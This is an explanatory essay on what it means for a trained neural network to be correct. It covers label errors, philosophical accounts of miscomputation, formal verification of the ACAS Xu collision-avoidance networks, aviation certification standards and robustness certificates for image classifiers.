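In one training image, a labeller has overlooked a man standing in the shadow of a lorry and entered the label "no pedestrian". The network has learned from many other images and returns "pedestrian". The training procedure counts this answer as an error because it differs from the label, and adjusts the weights to make it less likely. An engineer who opens the image will see the man and correct the label, so the label determines the right answer only until someone checks it against the image.

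Wrong labels are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels and then asked people to check them. On average, the reviewers rejected 51% of the flagged labels.

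This comes close to an experiment on Turner's criterion. When a network and a label disagreed, neither was assumed to be right, and a person looked at the picture. The results also cast doubt on ranking networks by test score. Northcutt and colleagues found that on corrected ImageNet labels, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

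In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues later reviewed by hand the remaining ImageNet errors of a few top classifiers and found that nearly half were not actually wrong. So as classifiers improve, labelling mistakes can make up a larger share of their measured error.

Inspection doesn't settle everything either. A labeller may have to decide whether a reflection in a shop window, or a passenger with one foot out of a bus, counts as a pedestrian. Labelling teams write guides for such cases, and a guide is more like a specification than any label is, since reviewers correct the labels that break it. But the guide is written for labellers who can already recognise a person, so it covers the awkward cases without defining how to recognise one.

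### The designers' intention

The engineer corrects the label because the company wants a car that doesn't run people over. This intention has an authority that the labels and the loss lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the difficulty of comparing a specification with somebody's mental states. The difficulty is greater here because the company has no written text between its intention and the weights.

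Manganini raises a deeper objection, which starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. All their earlier answers also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about this person makes it true that they meant addition all along, considers candidates such as mental images and dispositions, and finds none of them adequate.

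Manganini thinks the same difficulty affects specifications. A rule for the traffic lights at a crossing might require that at every moment the north light or the east light is red. The rule constrains red lights, and not green ones, only if its author meant red by "red". If no fact fixes what the author meant, no fact fixes which function the lights implement. Examining the lights can't settle this, because they produce only finitely many outputs and may be broken.

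The argument relies on Kripke's premise that there are no such facts, which Manganini adopts without defending. If the argument works, it also counts against seL4, so it can't explain what is peculiar about a trained network. But its point about finite evidence has a counterpart in engineering. The functions |x| and x² agree on N's two training examples, just as addition and quaddition agree on small numbers. A conventional program at least contains a plus sign, whose definition in the language covers numbers nobody has tried, while someone who trains a network supplies only example sums.

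### The users' demands

Kripke's own solution was that people may say someone means addition if that person's answers agree often enough with those of the rest of the community. Manganini finds a similar solution for artefacts in the work of Alessandro Buda and Giuseppe Primiero, who hold that a computing system is correct when the demands of all its users converge. They count designers, manufacturers and policymakers as users, along with the people who use the finished product. On this view, a specification records the uses that have turned out to be compatible.

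Suppose a small hardware fault keeps one traffic light red for a few seconds too long. Pedestrians discover they can cross while traffic in both directions waits. The habit spreads, and eventually the designer adds the pause to the specification instead of repairing the fault. The original rule never forbade two red lights, so Buda and Primiero can call the system correct throughout.

Other unplanned uses of software have had different outcomes. In 2000 a Japanese retiree, Tatsuo Horiuchi, took up painting with the drawing tools in Excel, and Manganini writes that Microsoft later improved those tools. In the same year a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman, spread the ILOVEYOU virus by email, as an attached script disguised as a love letter. Microsoft responded by updating its email program, Outlook, to block such attachments. Buda and Primiero hold that an unconventional use produces a miscomputation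 only if the specification explicitly disallows the result.

This is a realistic picture of how requirements develop, and it probably fits driverless cars quite well. But passengers want to arrive soon and pedestrians want the car to give way, and these demands may never converge. If they don't, the account gives us no way to judge whether the system is correct. It also doesn't settle whose demands should count most. For example, a six-year-old on a scooter submits no requirements, but hers are the most important for the engineers to get right.

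The missing level is again a problem when the definition of a miscomputation is applied to trained networks. Manganini admits that a network has no functional specification that designers could edit to explicitly allow or forbid a behaviour. They can only encourage or discourage patterns through the data, the architecture and so on. For this reason, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) define two further kinds of error in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*. An implementation miscomputation occurs when part of the system badly approximates what the designers intended, as represented by an ideal distribution or by the true answers. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what a user asked for. For example, when Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's image generator for a person holding a knife, they got cartoon characters without knives. Adding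 "in the kitchen" brought back realistic pictures with knives.

These definitions are easier to apply to a car, but they again depend on the designers' intention and the true answers, so the engineers still need a person to look at the picture.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Buda and colleagues also sort errors by the part of the system in which they arise.

| Part | In the driving example | Errors |
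|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The labelled street images | Design errors, such as too few scooters at dusk |
| Training procedure | The program that adjusts the weights | Design errors, such as a loss that doesn't suit the last layer |
| Trained network | The fixed function the car uses | Prediction errors, such as missing a child; justification errors, such as braking for the wrong reason |

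The categories overlap. A shortage of scooter images is a design error, and it appears on the road as a prediction error. If the engineers used one network to prepare the data for another, a single fault can be a prediction error in the first and a design error in the second. The scheme helps more with deciding where to start a repair than with deciding whether there is a fault.

A network makes a justification error when it gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, it might correctly report every pedestrian standing at a zebra crossing, but do so because people in the training images usually stood near white stripes. Its answers on the test images match the labels, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The same is true of a wolf detector that responds to snow, if every wolf in the test images stands in snow.

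Most engineers would still call this network faulty, because they expect its answer to depend on the person, a requirement the labels don't express. The requirement matters in practice because the network will probably fail when somebody crosses where there are no stripes. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks that had equal scores but behaved differently on other inputs, and networks like those can differ in this way.

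### Experimental validity

Primiero, as Angius and Symons summarise him, distinguishes three ways in which a computing system can be valid. A system is formally valid if a mathematical description of it complies with the specification. The seL4 refinement proofs established this kind of validity. Physical validity concerns the running machine at all its levels, so establishing it also requires testing. To assess experimental validity, people treat the system as a simulation and compare its results with what it simulates. Angius and Plebe think that trained networks can have only experimental validity.

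There is a reason to class neural networks with simulations, but the work starts from the other end. To simulate the weather, scientists translate equations into a program. Training a network produces the program first, and engineers then have to work out what mathematical function it computes.

In *Defining Formal Validity Criteria for Machine Learning Models*, Manganini and Primiero (2026) propose formal criteria for judging the match. They adapt relations that computer scientists use to compare two systems step by step, replacing exact behaviours with probabilities. The target can be the people at the kerb, of whom 70% step out and 30% wait.

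| Criterion | Requirement | Predictions that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bisimulation | The model's behaviours have the same probabilities as the target's | Steps out 0.7, waits 0.3 |
| Weak simulation | The model shows only behaviours of the target, each at least as probable as in the target | Waits 1.0 |
| Weak approximate simulation | Some of the model's behaviours match the target's, and others need not | Steps out 0.7, waits 0.2, vanishes 0.1 |

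Only a perfect classifier meets the strictest criterion, as Manganini says. Because probabilities add up to 1, a model can overestimate some behaviours only by underestimating others. The middle criterion, read literally, allows this only if the model leaves out the underestimated behaviours altogether. A network that predicts that everyone at the kerb will wait therefore passes. People at kerbs do sometimes wait, and the network gives this behaviour a probability of 1 where 0.3 would have been enough. A car that relied on this network would not slow down for anyone at the kerb.

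Manganini presents these definitions as groundwork to be fully worked out later, so a refined version might exclude this case. It would have to specify which behaviours a model may leave out. For a car, that would be a safety requirement, and somebody would have to give it authority.

This is a problem for the idea that experimental validity can replace correctness, because a simulation is valid if it is fit for its purpose, and people decide the purpose. A network without a complete specification can still have partial ones, such as the nine-foot limit on pedestrians. A detection that breaks the limit is incorrect if the company treats the limit as binding. Angius and Plebe are right about the network's general ability to recognise pedestrians, for which nobody has a formula, but they go too far when they extend their claim to everything one might require of a network.

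### An ordinary program after all?

One could also argue that a trained network is nothing special, because it runs as a sequence of instructions like any other program, and a simple one, without the kind of pointers or interrupts that occupied the seL4 team for years. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, grants that execution is much the same for both, but looks for the difference in what people do with programs. This follows the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept consists of the operations that go with it. People write conventional programs but train networks. To understand conventional code, they can study it or ask its author, but to understand one weight they would have to go back through the whole learning process.

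Size accounts for some of this difference. Petricek notes that proving a short algorithm correct is already a different activity from proving a compiler correct, though people write both by hand. He also points out that the number of routes data can take through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers. Ten layers of 100 nodes have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, routes. A conventional program with 67 yes-or-no branches in a row has even more paths, but programmers can reason about such programs, and do so every day, because they chose the branches and usually know what each is for.

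Conventional software often lacks a complete specification too. Smith pointed out that developers find bugs in specifications as well as in programs, and even the seL4 team kept revising its specification during the proof. Manganini cites Lehman, who concluded from studies of IBM's software development that a system becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. If correctness required a complete and stable specification, few programs of any kind could be correct.

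The remaining difference is in what developers can do once somebody notices a missing requirement. If the call-filtering app blocks a hospital, its developers can add a clause to the specification that lets hospitals through and check the code against it. When the car fails to detect the man in the shadow of the lorry, its engineers can correct the label, add more pictures of people in shadows and train again. The new network may well detect him, but the engineers won't have a clause to check it against, and they may not know which other people it has stopped detecting.

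## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with proved properties

The engineers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, had a table with an answer for every encounter the system was meant to handle. They turned to neural networks only because the table took up too much memory. The networks can be compared with the table, whereas engineers who train a network to recognise pedestrians have no such reference. Since 2017, researchers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks that nobody knows how to state for a pedestrian detector. They have also found encounters in which the networks' advice leads to a collision.

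### A table of advice and 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft need not turn. The other four are weak and strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, the intruder, in feet |
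| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
| τ | Seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the table's designers treated an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. They used dynamic programming, which works backward from the possible outcomes, to score every advisory in every situation. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned it out where the scores changed smoothly, which left 120 million grid points with five scores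 each. These 600 million scores still took up more than 2 gigabytes, far too much for the older computers that aircraft carry, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

A single network that approximated the table needed 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. The versions that verification researchers study have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes each, or 300 in all.

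A small error in a score is harmless unless it changes which advisory scores best. Trained with an ordinary squared-error loss, the single network matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then gave extra weight to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

### Whether the table is the specification

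The table determines an advisory for every input, because the designers use the nearest grid point for inputs that fall between points. It could therefore serve as a full specification that requires the networks to always choose the table's advisory. Engineers can check this at every grid point by running the network 120 million times. Julian and colleagues did so with the single network and found that it disagreed with the table at about 2% of the points.

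They did not treat every disagreement as a fault. In one simulated encounter, the networks advised a turn seven seconds before the table did and so avoided a near-collision. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters against 1.47), though it reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. These differences arise partly because the table's scores jump halfway between grid points, while a ReLU network's scores change continuously. For the same reason, no ReLU network could match the table's scores exactly.

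The engineers also revised the table when it served their ultimate aims badly, which were few collisions and few needless alerts. For example, it often interrupted a series of turns with "clear of conflict" before the danger had passed, so they changed its scores. By Turner's criterion, the table therefore had authority over the networks only some of the time.

### Ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did not try to prove that the networks match the table. They checked ten properties written by hand, each for an encounter in which the right kind of advice is fairly obvious. The third property requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft, the network does not return "clear of conflict". In symbols:

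{ 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 }
s ← f(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int)
{ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five scores in s }

In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. Angles are in radians, so an intruder flying in exactly the opposite direction has ψ = π, or about 3.14. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

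The formula covers fewer cases than the English sentence. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 flies in almost the same direction as one with ψ = 3.12. Both are coming nearly head-on, but the formula covers only the second. A verifier can't detect this mismatch, because it checks the network only against the formula.

### Covering infinitely many inputs

The precondition allows infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed. Lambert (1992), in the newsgroup discussion *Correctness of NNs* 25 years before Reluplex, doubted that anyone could prove a network reliable in such a setting. He thought that calling a network 100% reliable would require knowing every input, and that when all the inputs and answers are known, a lookup table is the easiest solution.

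William Armstrong, a computer scientist, answered the next day in *Re: Correctness of NNs* (1992). He agreed that one has to specify the inputs, but said that any set containing all of them will do. He added that a table for black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels would need 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, more than the physical universe could store. He also argued that testing could not replace proof, because a table of the test answers would pass every test.

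Modern verifiers work with sets of inputs, as Armstrong suggested. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, is easy to follow on the small network from the first section:

N(x) = 1.01·max(0, x) + 0.98·max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that N(x) is at most 1.05 for every x between −1 and 1. On that range, max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does max(0, −x). The output is therefore at most 1.01 + 0.98 = 1.99. This bound is correct for every x in the range, but it is too loose to prove the claim because the calculation allows both nodes to equal 1 at once, which no x can make happen.

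Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first node returns 0 and the output is at most 0.98. If x is between 0 and 1, the second node returns 0 and the output is at most 1.01. Both bounds are below 1.05, so the claim holds. Splitting at 0.5 instead would not be enough, because interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.485 for the piece from −1 to 0.5, which is still too loose.

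A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property of the kind it handles. Interval arithmetic with exact numbers is sound but not complete, since it failed to prove a true claim about N. Adding splits can make it complete, but the computation required grows with the number of nodes.

### Up to 2³⁰⁰ cases

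A ReLU node is active if it passes its input on unchanged and inactive if it returns zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every node, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check a linear property of it. N's two nodes have at most four combinations of states, while 300 nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Many of these combinations are impossible, just as N's two nodes cannot both be active, but the verifier has to find which ones.

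Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, is designed to avoid most of the splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property, building on the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Reluplex treats each ReLU node's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't match the ReLU function.

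Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network of the same shape as N. They ask whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. At first every variable is 0, so the output is too low, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The first node must then return 0.5 for the sum to be correct. The value entering that node is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which forces the network's input to be 0.5. The second node now receives −0.5 and correctly returns 0, so Reluplex has found a solution without any splits.

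If repairs to the same node keep failing, Reluplex splits on it and tries the active and inactive cases separately. It also keeps narrowing each variable's range. For instance, if the value entering a node can't be negative, the node must be active and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, after splitting on about 10% of the nodes, Reluplex often didn't need to split on the others.

### What Reluplex found

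Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks. Reluplex solved all eight, while the best of the other solvers solved three within the four-hour limit. The results for the ten properties were more mixed.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
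| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
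| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The third property took almost eight hours for its 42 networks, and the sixth took about 50 hours for a single one.

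The two false properties had different consequences. For the eighth property, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues planned to have the network retrained. The second property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advisory. They kept those networks and gave up the property, which had looked like a specification but wrongly described what the networks ought to do.

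These proofs also give a weaker guarantee than seL4's. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would be much slower. It periodically measures the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. One goal they named for later work was to produce proofs that a separate program could check, like Isabelle's.

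### Why some networks will always be hard

Reluplex's long running times come partly from the difficulty of the problem itself, which Katz and colleagues argued is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check once found, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The argument turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU node can evaluate this clause:

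y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. Otherwise, y is 0. A network can compute y for each of n clauses and add up the results, and the total is n only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can output n could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

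However, a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, while a variable in a formula must be exactly 0 or 1. The extended version of the 2017 paper adds a part to the network that is meant to exclude the values in between. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and the result must lie between 0 and ε. But for x = 0.5 the result is 0, so 0.5 is allowed. An easy repair is to require ½ − max(0, ½ − x) − max(0, x − ½) to equal zero instead, since for x between 0 and 1 this happens only if x is 0 or 1.

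In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never receive this kind of correction. It was possible here because the argument takes only a few pages.

The theorem concerns the worst case. It does not rule out fast proofs for the networks that engineers actually train.

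### Later verifiers

Newer verifiers rely on better bounds. Instead of giving each node a fixed range, they bound it by a straight line that still depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Substituting these into N gives

N(x) ≤ 1.01·(1 + x)/2 + 0.98·(1 − x)/2 = 0.995 + 0.015x

which is at most 1.01. So the claim that defeated interval arithmetic now follows without any split, because the lines keep track of the fact that one node falls as the other rises.

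The program α,β-CROWN combines such bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It came first in the 2026 round of an annual contest between verifiers, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest's problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, but these are tiny compared with another network in the contest, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The type of network can also be an obstacle. The people who proposed image transformers for the contest cut them down to two or three layers to make them manageable.

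Rounding is also still a problem. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, since one verifier might prove the exact property while another found an input that violated only the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another verifier's claim of proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when a fixed version of the software runs the network. If the input is allowed and the output falls just short of a violation, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't count against the other verifier. For inputs very close to the boundary, the answer can still depend on the choice of software.

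### Collisions in the closed loop

All ten properties concern a single run of a network. Researchers call them open-loop properties because they don't cover what happens next. In flight, the aircraft turns, its position changes, and a second later the system runs a network again on new inputs. Whether the aircraft collides with another depends on this repeated cycle, called the closed loop.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole loop is safe. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

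Bak and Tran worked backward from the collisions. An unsafe state is one in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided all such states into 1,267,200 small regions. For each region they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, rounded those positions, angles and speeds to a grid, and ran the network on each grid point. They kept only the states in which the network would have returned the advisory that led to the region, then went back another second. If no earlier states remain for any region, the system is safe. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, it has found a complete path from an ordinary flight to a collision.

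Because the inputs are rounded, the method only has to run the network on a finite number of them, whatever the network's size or design. Bak and Tran note that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. This is similar to Lambert's remark about known input sets, though here nobody has to store the table.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks also failed. In one encounter, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow aircraft. The system immediately calls for a turn, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a second, more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the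 angle θ jumps from −π to π. This jump moves the network's input from one end of its range to the other, although the intruder has hardly moved relative to the aircraft.

Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe under their assumptions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. It doesn't apply to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. The collisions are still evidence against the original networks, and the ideal assumptions strengthen that evidence by ruling out faulty sensors and slow responses as causes.

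### How the proofs and the collisions fit together

None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart, so the collisions don't contradict any of the proofs. The third property shows how little a proved property can contribute to safety. It applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will pass in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, the proof shows that the network calls for a turn when turning can no longer prevent a near-collision. The property is still a sensible check, because a network that returned "clear of conflict" at that point would be badly wrong.

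The precondition also covers only about one part in 40 million of the networks' intended input range, although that part contains infinitely many inputs. Of the ten properties, only the seventh covers a network's whole input range, and Reluplex timed out on it.

A proof that the networks always agree with the table would have covered every input, but it might not have prevented the collisions, because the table may give the same advice as the networks in those encounters.

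Simulation had not made the danger obvious either. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near-collision. The aircraft was never flying faster than about 452 feet per second in these near-collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882. Bak and Tran also object to judging a collision-avoidance system only by how much it reduces the number of near-collisions. A system can do well by that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

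### The embedding gap

A property has to be translated into the network's input scale before a verifier can use it. The third property is stated in feet and radians, but Julian and colleagues rescaled the inputs before training so that each varied over a range of about 1. On that scale, the band from 1,500 to 1,800 feet is about 0.005 wide.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about rescaled numbers with proofs about the physical system. The gap concerns the second of the three lemmas from the first section, which links a property of the network alone to a property of the network with its conversions. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code. Proof assistants like Isabelle can, but their users would have to write out and handle conditions on thousands of meaningless numbers.

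Their example is a car on a straight road in a changing crosswind. A small network reads the car's last two measured positions and corrects its sideways speed. Daggitt and colleagues prove that the car stays on the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step, the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and the network satisfies one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output c must satisfy

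−1.25 < c + 2·(current reading) − (previous reading) < 1.25

But before passing positions to the network, the software converts them from a range of −4 to 4 metres to a range of 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings, the left half of the condition becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c > 2.75. The formula doesn't show which positions on the road its numbers represent. Suppose engineers later extend the sensor's range to 5 metres on either side and retrain the network, but keep the old formula. Then 0.90625 stands for about 4.06 metres, and the verifier will check a condition that nobody intended.

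Daggitt and colleagues developed Vehicle, a language that lets people write the condition once, in metres. A compiler then produces the formulas for the verifier, a loss function for training and a statement for the proof assistant. The car is far simpler than two aircraft in flight, but its single condition contributes to safety in a way that the ten ACAS Xu properties do not, because Daggitt and colleagues chose it for a proof about the whole system.

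### Aviation rules for systems that learn

Developers of conventional airborne software show compliance with a standard called DO-178C, which relies heavily on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code they can't trace to any requirement may do something nobody asked for.

Weights can't be traced this way. When Julian and colleagues removed connections from their single large network, its advice changed sporadically across the whole range of inputs. They had expected this, since a weight in an early layer can affect every value in later layers. A developer could link the weights as a group to the full set of requirements, but a reviewer would learn nothing from that about unwanted behaviour, such as a turn back into an intruder's path.

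SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews how and why existing standards can't be reliably used for machine learning in aircraft. It then sets out what a new standard would need.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a new concept, "learning assurance", for AI that learns from data. Developers gather evidence about both the network and how they produced it. They describe the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, document the training, and test the trained network against its requirements. They then check that the version installed in the aircraft still behaves like the one they trained. A proof like those of Katz and colleagues could support the testing step, but the approach does not require one.

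These rules are still being written. In November 2025, EASA published a general framework for comment and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working on a joint standard since 2019. They released a draft for comment in August 2025, and their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists supporting material for the standard as a draft due in June 2027.

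According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. An unmanned aircraft that followed a network's advice with nobody watching would probably belong to a higher level of automation. EASA explores that level in the third issue of its guidance, which EASA (2026) still called "proposed" in a paper for a September conference.

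## Image classifiers certified against small changes in the input

Nobody knows how to write properties like those of ACAS Xu for an image classifier, so researchers instead prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image cannot change the label the network gives it. They call such a proof a robustness certificate.

Neural networks often change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples, and an attacker can use one to make the network report something false. A certificate rules out adversarial examples within a set distance of one image.

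### Robust and wrong

Let f be a classifier and x an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x by at most ε

Verifiers work with the score the network gives each label. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define the margin as the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is robust at x if the margin stays above zero for every allowed x′.

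Testing can't establish that a classifier gives the same answer under every small change to an image, because there are too many changes to try. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, stores each photograph as 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If every number may rise or fall by up to two levels, a single photograph has up to 5³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 2,148 digits. Verifiers cover all these versions at once with the interval bounds and case splits that they use on ACAS Xu.

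The definition compares the network's answers with each other, not with the correct label. Suppose a classifier receives two pixels, a and b, and returns "day" if a + b − 0.6 is positive and "night" otherwise. A photograph of a street lamp at night has the pixels 0.7 and 0.5, so the score is 0.6 and the classifier returns "day". If each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.4. The classifier is therefore provably robust at this image, even though it mislabels the image and every version of it within that limit.

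The classifier can also be right about an image without being robust to small changes in it. A photograph of a gloomy afternoon with pixel values 0.35 and 0.30 scores 0.05, so the classifier correctly answers "day". Darkening both pixels by 0.05 changes the answer to "night".

For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved it robust. This measure checks the network's answers against the correct labels, but only for the test images. A camera on the road will almost never record a picture within a few brightness levels of a test image. Engineers could run the verifier on each new picture, but they would have no correct label to compare with the network's answer.

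### How far verifiers get

The annual contest between verifiers shows roughly what they can prove. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time in 2017.

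The results for image classifiers are more uneven:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One classifier with 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
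| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the verifier settled every problem about it. Some of those problems let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The shares don't carry over to ordinary photographs, because the second, third and fifth sets exclude images that a simple method could certify.

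A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Its claims may be correct, but they are hard to interpret. The organisers penalise a false claim of proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the people who built this set had already discarded most images for which they could find one. They warn that testing on this set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

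Engineers can also train networks to be easier to certify. Ladner and colleagues list six such classifiers. For changes of up to 2/255 per value, one of them labels 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has certificates for 66.04%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57.19% correctly and has certificates for 35.49%.

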